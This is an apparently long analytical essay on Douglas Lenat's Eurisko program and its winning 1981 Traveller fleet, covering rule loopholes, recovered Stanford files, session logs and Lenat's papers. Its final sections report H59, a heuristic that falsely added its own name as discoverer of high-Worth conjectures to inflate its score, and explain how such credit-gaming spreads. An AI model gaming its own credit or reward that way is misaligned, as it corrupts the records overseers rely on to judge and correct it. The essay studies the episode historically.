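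No player in these discussions claims to have watched Lenat play. The closest account comes from a participant in the discussion *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* who stayed at home that year and heard about the winning fleet when a friend came back. He remembers realising "how simple it was now that it was in front of me". His account could be independent of Lenat's, but he wrote it down more than forty years later and mentions neither Lenat nor a computer.

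Another player, replying to collins355, said he wasn't there but had heard that launching Lenat's ships took 30 minutes. This is hard to reconcile with Lenat's statement that most of his matches lasted a few minutes, unless Lenat left out setup time.

Nearly everyone else is either repeating a published account or analysing the printed fleet. Neither group was in San Mateo, but this matters little for the analysts because other people can check their arithmetic.

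### Three memories from 1995

The mailing-list messages from DaMommio and colleagues give a rough idea of how far to trust players' memories. By June 1995, 14 years after the tournament, three of the players had forgotten or misremembered something about the winning fleet.

Wildstar didn't remember the printed listing, although he owned the issue, and Upton denied that the magazine had published it, although he had a file containing all of it. DaMommio remembered from an old magazine article that all the ships were identical, so that losing one only reduced the fleet's firepower. Clark, who had looked at the magazine, corrected him. DaMommio had remembered the fleet's most striking feature, since 75 of the 96 ships belonged to one class, but had forgotten the other details.

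FlightCommanderSolitude had owned TCS since it first went on sale, but had heard of Lenat only a couple of weeks before asking about him. So a player's failure to remember Lenat's win is very weak evidence against it. A confident memory of what the ships were like is not much stronger evidence unless it matches the listing.

### Thick armour on a cheap hull

The listing is useful for questions that can't be settled from memory, because players have quoted many of the rules behind it and one player has rebuilt two of the ship classes from those rules. It is fair to call a feature a "loophole" only if the rules allowed it and the game's designers didn't intend its effect, so both points need to be settled for each feature.

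*Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* reconstructs the Eurisko class with a rock hull that costs 8 million credits. The Garter is only slightly larger, but *What is a Safari Ship?* reconstructs it with a metal hull that costs 1,440 million. Using rock therefore saved about a tenth of the Eurisko ship's price, but the 12 points of armour that the designer added cost 4,329 million, a third of the price.

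The greater advantage was that a rock's own 6 points of armour were added to the most a designer could buy. The Eurisko class had 18 points, so small weapons were little threat to it. They could knock out its guns, but according to a player replying to collins355, only a meson gun could destroy the ship.

*High Guard* listed planetoid hulls with their price and armour, so none of this was a loophole. GDW also published its own planetoid design, the *Empress Troyhune*, in a 1981 book of warships that players quote in a discussion with Spinward Flow.

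Ships of 20,000 tons and over are also easier to hit, according to the same reply to collins355. Once they had dropped their tanks, all of Lenat's ships were below that threshold, though the Queller, at 19,600 tons, and the Cisor, at 19,980, were only just under. Opponents' fleets of twenty huge ships were above it. Designing up to a threshold is ordinary practice in any game with brackets, and a player in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* thought that any competent designer would stay under 20,000 tons whenever possible.

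### Guns that were there to be hit

Kenneth Hagler, a player on the 1995 mailing list, noticed that the fleet had a lot of nearly useless energy weapons. He suspected they were there to exploit the rule that a lone battery loses its strength one point at a time. Hans Rancke-Madsen agreed that the "crappy extra weapons" were really armour. As he remembered the rules, the defender chose which system in a category a hit removed, so a player could give up a useless laser before a useful missile battery.

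This protection was almost free. In the reconstructions, the Eurisko class's laser battery takes up 1 ton and costs 3 million credits, and its energy-weapon battery takes up 2 tons and costs 2 million. Together the batteries have seven points of strength to lose, and they account for 0.04% of the ship's price.

The Cisor has the same two batteries. If Rancke-Madsen was right about the defender's choice, they were more useful on the Cisor, because they could take hits in place of its meson gun. The Garter and the Queller carry 14 and 22 batteries of each type, so they don't use the trick. The trick appears on 79 of the 96 ships.

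"Loophole" is a fair word here because the practice, though the rules allowed it, depended on a quirk in how they removed weapons. Housman wanted to abolish the practice for that reason.

### Many missiles and the arithmetic of numbers

If the version with 54 missile batteries per ship is right, the 75 ships of the main class had 4,050 in total, and even at 29 per ship they had 2,175. A small missile battery does little to a well-armoured ship except damage its weapons, but thousands of them could quickly disarm a fleet of twenty ships.

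Players generally believe that only spinal mounts can destroy ships, but in Lenat's example of a typical battle, his fleet sinks all twenty enemy ships while its own spinal mounts stay in the rear. He may have counted disarmed ships as sunk, or his opponents' ships, which he described as having low armour, may have been easier to destroy with missiles than these players assume.

Pete put the success of the main fleet down to Lanchester's law, a formula from the theory of real warfare. Suppose that *x* small ships fight *y* large ones, and that each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemy ships still firing. Then

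*x*² − *ky*²

stays the same throughout the battle. Here *k* compares the rate at which one large ship kills small ones with the rate at which one small ship kills large ones. Because the numbers are squared, a fleet with four times as many ships can win even if *k* is nearly 16.

Lenat's example starts with 96 ships against 20 and reaches 46 against 1. Putting both pairs into the formula gives a *k* of about 18. The large ships were very good individually, but their combined strength was 18 × 20², or 7,200, against 96², or 9,216, for Lenat's fleet. With the same *k*, his opponent would have needed about 23 large ships for an even fight. These figures are rough, since *k* comes out at 15 for the first exchange alone and 23 for the last two, and opponents resigned long before the end anyway. They suggest that Lenat's fleet had a solid advantage but was not unbeatable.

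*High Guard* suited a strategy based on numbers because it has no map, so any ship in the battle line can fire at any target in the enemy's line. This strategy doesn't really exploit a loophole in the rules.

The unlimited supply of missiles is closer to one, though it was a simplification that every entrant could use. The Eurisko class didn't depend on it either. A player in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* worked out that reducing the ship's agility from 2 to 1 would free 550 tons, enough for about 100 rounds of missiles, and make the ship cheaper. At Housman's proposed 30 missiles per ton, 550 tons of missiles would last a ship with 54 batteries about 51 rounds if every launcher fired each round. Both figures are far more than Lenat's matches needed.

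### Could the Wasp hold the line?

In the final, Lenat threatened to leave one agile ship in the battle line while the rest of the fleet made repairs. On a later page of *CT Only*, players worked out how long the repairs would take. Ships could repair everything except critical hits, crew losses and shattered fuel tanks. A spinal mount of strength 12 would need about 43 turns. This agrees with the repair rule if each success restores one point, because a roll of 9 or more comes up 10 times in 36, and 12 ÷ (10/36) is 43.2. A badly damaged ship might be out for 30 to 100 turns, and 100 turns is more than a day of continuous combat in the game.

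So the Wasp had to survive a long time, and players disagree about whether it could. Lenat called his small ship nearly impossible to hit. A participant in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* replied that every ship in Lenat's own fleet could hit a Wasp, though he didn't show the calculation.

If he was right, the threat was largely a bluff. The lowest possible chance of a hit is 1 in 36, the odds of rolling a double six. At those odds, 4,050 missile batteries would score about 112 hits per round, and the Wasp's profile shows no sandcasters or nuclear damper to stop them. If the runner-up had a tenth as many batteries, he could still expect about 11 hits, enough to disable the Wasp's one battery of strength 9 if each hit reduced its strength by a point. With the line disarmed, he could fire on the ships under repair. Lenat had six more Wasps, but repairs took dozens of turns.

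The trick therefore worked only if the runner-up's weapons could not hit. That is possible, because penalties for agility and a better computer can raise the required roll above 12. The runner-up had good reason to check this, and he did some calculations before resigning.

The player replying to collins355 thought a large weapon, the spinal particle accelerator, would kill a Wasp easily, and the Queller carried one for that purpose. In the discussion with Spinward Flow, another player said missile bays would also destroy such a ship in "a storm of crits". Most of Lenat's opponents had a spinal mount on every ship, so some may have had a weapon that could do this. As far as his papers show, Lenat made the threat only to the runner-up, who had few large weapons, and a fleet like Lenat's own was the kind most vulnerable to it.

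The rules seem to have allowed each step of the plan. Pete accepted that a lawyer could make a case for it, but called it "extremely gamey" and thought the referee should have refused it and made the two fleets fight. A player talking to Spinward Flow was less critical, and thought anyone planning a fleet at that technology level should have expected very agile ships and brought something to hit them. Both have a point. An agile ship is a normal design and the Queller is a normal answer to it, but restarting a lost battle as often as necessary is a loophole, which the organisers closed the next year by banning repairs.

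Lenat might have won the final anyway. In *CT Only*, a player estimated that if two fleets of only Eurisko-class ships fought, each side would be repairing damage as fast as the other inflicted it after about 65 rounds. Meson guns would then decide the battle. Lenat had four of them on the Cisors, but nobody knows how many the runner-up had.

### Slow, weak and unable to get home

Hagler had played in a long TCS campaign, and Lenat's fleet went against everything that had worked there. He wrote that ships that slow would be hard to miss. He thought the small batteries were too feeble to hit anything agile, and he called the Cisor's speed pathetic. He considered the fleet's worst flaw to be that no ship could jump without drop tanks. An enemy could shoot the tanks off, retreat, and wait 30 days for the whole fleet to run out of fuel and surrender.

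He also saw that this "doesn't matter in a one-shot tournament", and asked what he was missing, since the fleet had won. Part of the answer is that Lenat's ships would have dropped their tanks on arrival, leaving no tanks to shoot off. The tournament also restored each winner's fleet before the next match and gave no credit for getting home. A participant in *What is a Safari Ship?* described an event in which a fleet had to jump three parsecs to reach each new opponent and left its stragglers behind. That event would have favoured other designs, and Lenat's ships would have forfeited the second round.

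Rancke-Madsen expected Lenat's fleet to lose in Hagler's campaign, but pointed out that the campaign's referee had changed the rules a great deal. The fleet's slowness also mattered less than it seemed to, because most opponents relied on one big gun per ship, which could kill only one target at a time however easily it hit.

The TCS booklet, as players quote it in *What is a Safari Ship?*, let a designer add drop tanks "to any ship for Trillion Credit Squadron provided the cost is paid". GDW had designed warships with them before the tournament. One player estimated that the tanks of the Gazelle class, from issue 4 of the magazine, added about 67% to the hull, and those of a ship in *High Guard* added 33%. Lenat's added 50%. His fleet was new because it had no other way to travel. It is reasonable to call that a "loophole", since the organisers evidently wanted squadrons that could move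 between stars.

One participant in Pete's discussion thought the tanks looked like Lenat's idea rather than the program's. Lenat's papers don't support that, since he traced the fighter that discards its own travelling equipment to one of Eurisko's heuristics.

A subtler objection concerns the ship's size. *High Guard* sets aside 2% of "the ship's tonnage" for the bridge, and bases part of the crew on "tons of ship". Players in *What is a Safari Ship?* argued at length over whether that includes the drop tanks:

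| | Without tanks | With tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Size for the calculation, tons | 11,100 | 16,650 |
| Bridge, tons | 222 | 333 |
| Marines | 35 | 50 |
| Result with 29 missile batteries | Fits | 9 tons too big |

Seven of those 9 tons come from a heavier fibre-optic computer that isn't in the printed profile, so with the right computer the ship is 2 tons over. With 54 missile batteries, the excess would be about 100 tons, or 1% of the ship, so on the strict reading a fleet with that many batteries was illegal.

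The listing shows that Lenat left the tanks out of the calculation. It gives 35 marines, and at the required three per thousand tons the hull alone needs 34. The player's rebuilt Garter, calculated the same way, also has the listed crew of 170 and comes within half a per cent of the listed price. GDW printed the ships without correcting them.

### Who else thought of rocks?

A person could come up with the main design without Eurisko, since the runner-up in San Mateo had much the same idea. How he met the jump requirement is unknown, though a participant in Pete's discussion was willing to bet that he used tenders to carry his ships.

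Housman's remark about rocks adds little, since he may have meant only Lenat and the runner-up. If *Note to Self* is right that the other two winning fleets that summer were conventional, the idea was uncommon. Only one entrant besides Lenat is known to have had it.

GDW understood part of the argument too. Its notes on the *Empress Troyhune* compare large battleships with battle riders, which save space by relying on a tender's jump drive. Eight 50,000-ton riders and their tender cost about as much as two of the largest dreadnoughts and had "much greater firepower and survivability". GDW published the notes in 1981, possibly after the tournament.

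Later players have found the design fairly obvious. One in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* divided all TCS fleets into serious squadrons of battle riders and "chump" squadrons of battleships. Another, in Pete's discussion, wrote that trial and error had led most players to the same extremes. But they were writing long after GDW had printed Lenat's fleet. The player whose friend described the fleet to him found it simple only once he had heard it. Good ideas often seem simple once explained, so his reaction is not much evidence that this one was easy to think of.

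Better fleets may also have existed. An experienced player in *CT Only* argued that fighters and small frigates beat cruisers like Lenat's at technology level 12, because they are very hard to hit and can disarm larger ships. Another replied that a frigate with a large missile bay could destroy ten fighters in about 60 rounds without taking any damage, but they didn't play it out. Wildstar had suggested in 1995 that a clever player could design a fleet specifically to beat Lenat's, or that there was no best fleet because each might lose to some other.

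Nobody else is known to have brought the whole combination of the rocks, a screen for use against other rocks, and a weapon to destroy an enemy's screen. This combination decided the final, though it was a smaller achievement than discovering the armoured missile ship.

### Program, simulator or Lenat

The sceptics among these players accept that Lenat won but doubt that Eurisko deserves much credit. One in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* described the work as fairly trivial computing, in which the program tried out designs and its programmer kept adjusting the program until it found where the game broke down. A participant in *CT Only* thought Lenat was more likely to have had "enthusiastic club support" than to have built a real artificial intelligence. The participant offered no evidence of a club, and Lenat wrote that nobody connected with the program had played the game,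 although he did talk to people about it beforehand.

Others reply that a novice could hardly have beaten devoted players without a powerful tool, and that other entrants would have done the same computing if it had been trivial. The second argument is weak, because presumably few entrants had a machine like Lenat's. According to the same participant in *CT Only*, the TCS booklet did recommend an adding machine and suggest programming a home computer. But another participant doubted that a 1981 home computer, with 48 kilobytes of memory, could have handled ten thousand simulated battles.

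Players have found a use for every class in the fleet except the three Bees, because they can't see why anyone would want a fighter with agility 0. One suggestion is that the Bees used up spare money, though Lenat had enough left for several more. Another is that Eurisko produced the design and Lenat left it in because he couldn't tell what it was for. A useless ship is equally plausible as a leftover from an automated search or as a mistake by someone who had never played.

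A better test would be whether an ordinary program finds the same fleet. In *CT Only*, one participant proposed a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a design, keeps the versions that win the most simulated battles, and repeats. He expected it to do better than a person working by hand, though it might settle on a fleet that beats similar fleets but loses to very different ones.

Another participant objected that a search can only be as good as its simulator. Calculating damage is easy, but a program must also decide which ships to put in the line and what to shoot at. If it puts every ship in the line, the enemy will quickly wreck the Cisors and Quellers, and the search will reject them as a waste of money. He thought a genetic algorithm might produce the Eurisko class this way, but hardly the entire fleet. A third participant disagreed, because *High Guard* leaves players so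 few decisions that simple statistics could handle most of them.

If the objection is right, either Eurisko's simulator modelled some tactics or Lenat supplied them. Lenat's story of the lifeboat suggests a bit of both. Even a crude simulator could have shown that an agile ship was hard to hit, since the lifeboat was alone in the line only because the rest of its fleet was gone. Using such a ship as cover for repairs takes more understanding of the rules, and Lenat listed the restart idea as joint work.

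None of the participants reported a finished attempt. One had written much of a battle simulator in Common Lisp. It sent every working ship into the line and picked targets at random. He thought it could run a round of combat until he looked at the code and found he had never completed that part. Another had given the job to a team of undergraduates the year before, and it "proved a little too much" for them.

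## The program files and papers recovered from Stanford

Lenat's own program has turned up, so anyone who wants to repeat the fleet search no longer has to write a new one. Outsiders had no copy for about forty years. According to *Doug Lenat’s source code for AM and EURISKO*, the page that announced the find, Lenat told people who asked for AM or Eurisko in later decades that he hadn't kept either. Some sceptics suspected that the code would show how much of the work people had done by hand.

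### Four file names in a thesis

On 24 November 2023, a programmer known as white-flame remarked in an online discussion that Lenat had once shared his software much more freely. In his doctoral thesis, Lenat gave the directory where AM was stored and the names of its files, and joked that anyone who wanted to steal the program should take all four. Names like TOP6 and CON6 are rare enough to search for, unlike "AM", and white-flame found them on SAILDART, Bruce Baumgart's public archive of files from the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's computer.

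The files were in an account labelled DBL (Douglas Bruce Lenat), which also held Eurisko and some Traveller files. Earlier searches missed them because the account was password-protected until Lenat died in August 2023.

Lenat may well have been telling the truth when he said he had no copies. The archive had preserved an old computer account of his, and the announcement doesn't indicate that he had gone back to it. The LessWrong entry suggests he may have maintained the code for use with Cyc, perhaps under commercial ownership, but this is only a guess.

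### Running the recovered program

Another programmer, seveno4, soon ran Eurisko in Medley Interlisp "with almost no changes". Medley descends from the Lisp system that Xerox developed for its own machines, so code from that period has a fair chance of working in it. According to the instructions published with Lenat's recovered code, the user compiles and loads a single file called EUR, types the command Snazzy to turn on the graphics, and starts the program. An optional number from 0 to 100 controls how much it prints.

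The recovered files show that Eurisko existed as a working program and not only as a description in journals, but they don't establish who designed the Traveller fleets. The instructions don't mention Traveller, and Eurisko could run on arithmetic without containing any ships.

The recovered version may also differ from the one Lenat used for the tournaments. He ran the fleet searches on Xerox 1100s, Lisp machines that could save their whole working memory as an image. An image of Eurisko would have included every unit and its current Worth. No image from Lenat's machines is known to survive, and any he saved are probably lost.

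An image would be more useful than source code, which gives only the program as loaded at the start. An image from the end of June 1981 would also have held what Eurisko had added after weeks of simulated battles, including any design rules it had written and the name of the heuristic that created each one.

SAILDART preserves files from the SAIL computer, so it has work from the Xerox machines only if Lenat copied it across. He did move files between computers. His thesis gave AM's location as SUMEX, another Stanford computer, but white-flame found a copy in the SAIL account. The Snazzy command, unless seveno4 added it, is a small hint that the recovered Eurisko is a version for machines with graphical displays, like the Xerox 1100.

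### Dates on the files

The archive dates each file, and the dates run from before the tournaments to after them. Lenat (1981) saved the log of a long Eurisko session on 20 March 1981. A draft paper by a colleague, Russell Greiner, is dated one week later. Both predate the earliest dated Traveller unit, the energy gun of 4 June, by more than two months. Housman's draft of new tournament rules is from February 1982. A curriculum vitae by Lenat (1983) is dated 11 January 1983, so he was probably still using the account after both wins.

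The dates also show that the newest copies of a program's files may not belong together. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame points out that one file in the AM collection is much newer than the rest. At some point Lenat also split the file called TOP6 in the thesis into two, TA and TB. Loading the latest version of every file could produce a combination that Lenat never ran, so the older versions that survive in the archive may be needed instead.

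Eurisko could present the same problem. If someone loaded Traveller units from 1982 into a version of the program from early 1981, a failure might mean only that the two didn't match.

### What the Traveller files could show

The announcement doesn't name the Traveller files. They are mixed in with Eurisko's files and are harder to separate than AM's main files, which the thesis lists. By January 2024, White-flame had roughly grouped the account's contents by topic, and the people working on the code later promised to release the Traveller material. By late 2026, nobody was known to have produced a fleet with the recovered program.

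One Traveller document in Lenat's files, Housman's draft, is a text about rules, not part of the program. Four other kinds of material would provide more information about the fleets.

The first is the set of 146 Traveller units. A reader could compare a recovered energy gun unit line by line with the one Lenat printed, and use the other units to check how accurately he had entered the rules. The MyCreator slots would show whether Eurisko had added any units of its own.

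The battle simulator would help resolve the players' disagreement about tactics. If the simulator could hold ships back and repair them, Eurisko might have found the restart trick on its own.

Fleet designs should be easy to recognize, because the class names Garter, Cisor and Queller and the ship size of 11,100 tons are as distinctive as TOP6. A dated series of designs could show how abruptly the fleet changed from twenty large ships to ninety-six. A listing of the 1982 fleet would be even more valuable, since none is known.

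The last kind is notes or logs from the morning reviews. Lenat told Johnson that he simply "had the program go off and design a fleet". A record of what he deleted and rewarded each morning would show how much the program did between corrections, and might explain what he meant by 60 per cent.

If none of this turns up at SAILDART, the gap will be weak evidence against Lenat, because he did the work on other machines.

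### A night's work in March 1981

The log from 20 March begins at 1:28 a.m. The user, presumably Lenat, declined a full initialization, set the level of printed detail to 23, and started the program. It then completed 117 tasks without any recorded input from him.

Eurisko began with perfect squares. It had no examples of them, so it proposed to find some and rated the task at 825. The task required results from the squaring operation, which Eurisko also lacked, so it postponed the task, gathered 200 such results, and then collected 200 perfect squares. It later found 78 prime numbers, 200 even numbers and 200 odd numbers. There are exactly 78 primes up to 400, so it was probably just testing the whole numbers to about 400.

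Much of the session was less productive than this. Of the first 118 tasks, 64 consisted of picking a unit to look at. At one point Eurisko looked at 35 units in a row without finding anything to do.

The more interesting work began when it reached H1, one of its own heuristics. H1 deals with actions that occasionally produce something valuable but mostly produce trash, and recommends looking for narrower versions of them. Eurisko applied H1 to H1 itself. It then made 17 attempts to alter a slot, either in H1 or in four other units, and usually chose the slot at random. Eight attempts found no meaningful change. The other nine each produced a new unit:

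| New unit | What changed | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| H1-1 | Its short description, "Specialize a sometimes-useful action", lost its first and last words | None |
| H1-2 | Its printed code proposes a search for sub-slots instead of specializations | A different kind of task |
| H1-3 | It uses the Worth of H1-2 instead of H1's in scoring a conjecture | A slightly different score |
| H1-4 | The number that controls when its message prints fell from 13 to 9 | Only on what the user sees |
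| H1-5 | It checks for direct applications instead of all applications | A narrower condition |
| Abbrev-1 | Its Worth fell from 300 to 26 | Lower priority |
| Abbrev-2 | Its Worth fell from 300 to 283 | Slightly lower priority |
| Worth-1 | Its Worth fell from 300 to 272 | Slightly lower priority |
| Worth-2 | Its category changed from "slot" to "non-criterial slot" | Unclear |

(Abbrev and Worth are the units that describe those two slots, so Eurisko was altering its own record of what a Worth is.)

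Only H1-2 and H1-5 look as if they might do something usefully different from H1. H1-2 is doubtful, because the log records a change from the name H1 to H1-1, but the printed code contains a different change instead.

Eurisko searched for applications of all five H1 variants, and none appear in the log. This isn't strong evidence that the variants were useless, because Eurisko also had no recorded applications for H7, the heuristic that had proposed looking for squares and primes. Its records were evidently incomplete.

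The log also makes it possible to work out how a new unit's Worth affected what the program did next. After creating a unit, Eurisko added a task to look for instances of it. For the four units derived from Abbrev and Worth, the task's rating fits the formula

rating = (Worth of the new unit + 701) / 2,

with any fraction dropped. The 701 is presumably the Worth of H4, the heuristic that proposed these tasks. Abbrev-2, with a Worth of 283, got a rating of 492, while Abbrev-1, with 26, got 363. Eurisko therefore put one task 129 points below the other because of two numbers it had apparently picked at random.

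The user interrupted Eurisko at task 118, while it was trying to gather results for a function called BestChoose, and opened two heuristics, H12 and H2, in the editor. He later interrupted the same task at least three more times, perhaps because it was taking too long.

H2 deletes units (concepts) that have created a lot of garbage and have a Worth of 175 or less. Before each deletion, it applies a set of "hindsight" rules to the unit. This agrees with the example of H12 that Lenat published in *EURISKO*.

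So Eurisko could choose and carry out tasks for a long stretch on its own, as Lenat claimed. But during the same session, a person had the rules for discarding its failures open in an editor, and his edits might have influenced anything it produced later that night.

By the evening of 29 March, the program had a further safeguard, a test for duplicate units. In its first 89 tasks it created 11 new units and immediately marked four of them for destruction because they matched existing units in every slot the test compared. The test ignored changes to a unit's category, its short description or its own Worth. It would also have eliminated five of the nine units from 20 March, leaving H1-2 to H1-5. Lenat presumably added the test after seeing how many trivial variants the program was making.

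A unit called HAvoid2AND also existed by then. Its name fits the rule in Lenat's published example against replacing AND with OR, but it doesn't show whether the program or a person wrote the rule.

Neither session involved Traveller, where Eurisko could test each new fleet in a simulated battle and reject a bad design within half an hour. It had no comparable way to find out whether H1-5 was better than H1, so a low yield of useful heuristics in March is compatible with a good yield of fleets in June. The low yield does help explain Lenat's morning reviews, because he would have had to discard much of a night's output like this.

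### Greiner's unfinished overview

Greiner described the program in *Overview of EURISKO* (1981), a week after the first of these sessions. He worked in Stanford's Heuristic Programming Project and credited the whole concept of Eurisko to Lenat. He was a colleague rather than an outside witness, but he wrote before there was a tournament win to explain.

His draft reports no results. Most of it describes what "the full eventual EURISKO system" would do. The main example is an "imaginary scenario" in which a user teaches the program to design computer chips. The program asks what kind of task it is, connects the answers with what it knows of physics and computer science, chooses how to represent the data, and proposes design rules, such as placing the biggest objects first. Greiner warned readers that the dialogue was meant to convey only the program's flavour, and that real exchanges would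 not be in English.

He was more definite about the design. Eurisko was built on RLL, a language for building representation languages, which stored even its own basic operations as units. For example, to make the program run its least interesting task first, a person would only need to find the part that chooses the next task and change a "<" to a ">". Storing operations this way was also supposed to let Eurisko make such changes to itself.

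In March 1981, Greiner wrote that the user was then responsible for "almost all of the significant changes", and that he expected Eurisko to improve its own performance "in the near term". He was referring to changes to the program's own workings, such as its heuristics and control procedures, rather than to discoveries in a subject like number theory. In the log from the week before, Eurisko was already altering copies of H1, but few of the changes were significant, which fits Greiner's description.

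He also listed three ways to make a new heuristic: narrowing an old one, generalizing from particular cases, and carrying a rule over from another subject by analogy. The third seemed hardest to him, and he admitted, "We do not yet have much to say about this."

The draft has gaps where evidence should have gone. Greiner left notes to himself to "throw in a few examples" of real heuristics and to show how the program's introspection could lead to its improvement. On the title page he described the draft as a paper "not submitted" to that August's main artificial intelligence conference.

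Eurisko may have improved a great deal in the 14 weeks left before the San Mateo tournament, since Lenat was evidently changing it from week to week. But Greiner's remark makes it harder to believe that the program of July 1981 was reorganizing its own methods without much help. Producing the fleets required only a program that could vary a design, simulate a battle and keep the rules that worked.

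### Two documents in Feigenbaum's papers

Stanford's library has two more documents from the relevant period, separate from the SAILDART find, in the papers of Edward Feigenbaum, who founded the Heuristic Programming Project. The library catalogues one of them, *Eurisko Proposal Folder with draft proposal* (Lenat, 1982), as an email printout of 18 March 1982. That date falls between the two tournaments, when Lenat would have had reason to tell a funder what Eurisko had achieved.

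The other is *Revuew of Doug Lenat's EURISKO Project* (Hayes-Roth, 1983; the spelling is the catalogue's), a three-page review written in May 1983, ten months after the second tournament. The catalogue names Barbara Hayes-Roth as the author and Feigenbaum and Michael Genesereth as contributors. Greiner had thanked Genesereth for his large part in Eurisko's design, so at least one of the three knew the program well.

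The catalogue does not summarize her conclusions, and the review's existence shows only that colleagues were assessing the project. The review could still be valuable evidence of how much of the work Eurisko did, because reviewers inside the project could have asked Lenat for a demonstration, which no Traveller player could have done. Both documents are open to researchers.

### Checking a program against its description

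Other researchers had already tried to compare what Lenat wrote about a program with how it worked. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna complained that AM's techniques remained obscure despite its impressive performance. They had to judge those techniques mainly from Lenat's thesis. *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko* attributes some of the later disputes to critics misunderstanding Lenat's informal pseudocode. Lenat and Brown defended the work in a longer version of *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*.

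Their dispute is a useful precedent because it concerned Lenat's description of AM more than its results. AM could have rediscovered prime numbers, as Lenat reported, even if his description misled readers about how it did so. Similarly, Eurisko may really have produced the fleets even if its search was cruder, or depended more on Lenat, than his account suggests. Ritchie and Hanna couldn't settle such questions by running AM. Now that its source code is public, readers can at least compare it with the thesis, if they find the right versions of the files.

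Researchers have since done this kind of work on other early programs. *Executable Archaeology* (2026), a paper on the 1956 theorem-proving program Logic Theorist, proposes its title as a name for studying old systems by reconstructing and running their original code. *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming* (2026) applies the method to the Heuristic Compiler, a 1961 program by Herbert Simon that wrote short pieces of code. The AI model Claude added 11 missing operations to the interpreter and fixed several others. The recovered program then exactly reproduced all but one of Simon's published examples. It failed to compile the remaining one, a routine called J3, until the researchers removed one of the two descriptions of J3 from its data. Its output then matched Simon's.

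Rerunning the program for that exception showed that the published result was correct, but that the surviving copy needed a repair to produce it. A reader who had tried only the J3 example might have concluded that Simon had made up the result.

Eurisko is harder to check because it made many choices at random. On both 20 and 29 March it produced five variants of H1, but not the same five, so a new run can't be expected to match an old log line by line. The opening tasks should still match, at least in finding 78 primes, and so should broader features, such as how many of the new units are trivial.

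A rerun of the Traveller search could be compared with GDW's printed listing of the 1981 fleet, but the original search also included Lenat's decisions every morning. A run without them could test the program's share directly. If it started from twenty conventional ships and arrived at slow, armoured missile ships with nobody choosing among the results, Lenat's figure of 40 per cent would understate Eurisko's share. A failure would be harder to interpret, because Lenat might have done more than he admitted, the Traveller units might be incomplete, or the surviving version of Eurisko might be the wrong one.

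## The heuristic that credited itself

The story of the self-crediting heuristic comes from one paragraph of *EURISKO*, the 1983 paper. Lenat wrote that H59, one of the first heuristics the program synthesized, quickly reached nearly the highest possible Worth, 999. He was excited, but when he examined the rule he couldn't see what was so good about it. He then monitored it closely and found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 "put its own name down as one of the discoverers".

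A conjecture in Eurisko was a unit like any other, with its own Worth. On 20 March 1981, for example, the program created Conjec-1, a guess that narrower versions of the heuristic H1 might be more useful than H1 itself. The phrase "one of the discoverers" suggests that H59 added its name without removing the others.

Lenat wrote "we" throughout the paragraph but named nobody else who had seen the rule. He printed the whole unit for the energy gun but did not print H59. He gave no date and did not say which heuristic had produced H59 or what happened to it afterwards.

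Lenat introduced H59 under the heading "Heuretics", his word for the study of heuristics. He treated this as a separate domain from games, and reached it six pages after he had finished discussing the Traveller tournaments. Just before introducing H59, he mentioned naval fleet design, but only as an example of a subject in which Eurisko could find concepts, heuristics, and heuristics for finding heuristics. He never said what Eurisko was working on when H59 appeared, so the paper neither supports nor rules out a connection between the rule and the fleets.

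### The heuristic that deleted itself

After H59, Lenat described a second bug, which he called "even stranger". During what he described as a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko synthesized a heuristic that all machine-synthesized heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. The rule also applied to itself, and it was one of the first heuristics Eurisko chose to eliminate, which solved the problem.

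Lenat attributed this to luck. If Eurisko had 20 machine-made heuristics and deleted them in random order, the rule that condemned them would have had a 15% chance of being among the first three deleted. On average, nine or ten others would have been deleted before it. Lenat didn't say how many heuristics Eurisko lost, or whether he restored them.

The ending also depends on how Eurisko carried out the deletions. H2, the rule for deleting units that produce garbage, goes through a whole list of them in a single action. If the rule that condemned other rules worked the same way, it would probably have kept deleting after its own unit was gone, because Lisp was already running its code. For the rule's deletion of itself to end the problem, Eurisko must have handled the deletions one at a time and gone back to the rule, or to the reasons for each task, in between. That is plausible, since Eurisko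 rechecked a task's reasons before starting it.

In the session of 29 March 1981, Eurisko tried to generalize H19, a rule that deletes new units that duplicate existing ones. It tried to alter the slot that does the deleting, but found no meaningful change to make. A successful change could have produced a rule that deleted far too much. The attempt makes Lenat's second story easier to believe, but no such rule appears in that session.

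### How a heuristic earned credit

The Lenat log of 20 March 1981 shows most of the steps by which a heuristic got credit. When H1 proposed a search for narrower versions of itself, it attached the entry "CreditTo H1" to the task. Another heuristic, H3, then created a more specific task by choosing one slot of H1 to alter. The new task carried the entry "CreditTo H3 H1", with the latest contributor first. H5, which chooses several slots, produced tasks marked "CreditTo H5 H1".

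If a task created a new unit, Eurisko could look up the heuristics responsible in a slot called Creditors. The log doesn't show the program copying the names from the task into this slot, but H2 reads them from there. After each task, H2 collects the creditors of any new units and looks for those whose results have never led to anything further. It deletes any of these with a Worth of 175 or less, so being credited could harm a heuristic as well as help it.

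The last step is the change in H1's Worth, which was 705 when Eurisko reached task 143, 707 at task 151 and 713 at task 200. The log doesn't contain the formula for the increase, which was more complicated than one point for each new unit. Between tasks 200 and 214, Eurisko created two more units with H1 among the names to credit, but H1's Worth stayed at 713.

A higher Worth then raised the ratings of the tasks H1 proposed, because H1, like H4, averaged its own Worth into each rating. If H1's Worth rose from 500 to 999, a task about a unit with a Worth of 500 would go from a rating of 500 to 749 and come up much sooner. H1 also used its own Worth to score its conjectures, so a heuristic with an inflated Worth could pass some of the inflation on to whatever it produced.

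False names could also do harm beyond the scores. Lenat wanted Eurisko to keep records on its own units so that it could find patterns, for example in everything one person had entered or in a new heuristic's attempts to find examples. If H59 had put its name on the best conjectures, any pattern based on those names would have been misleading.

### How a useless rule can overtake useful ones

An invented example shows why a rule like H59 would rise so fast. Suppose Eurisko has three useful heuristics, each with a Worth of 500. In every round, each makes ten conjectures, three good and seven poor. For each good conjecture, Eurisko adds 20 points to the Worth of every heuristic named as a discoverer. For each poor one, it subtracts 5.

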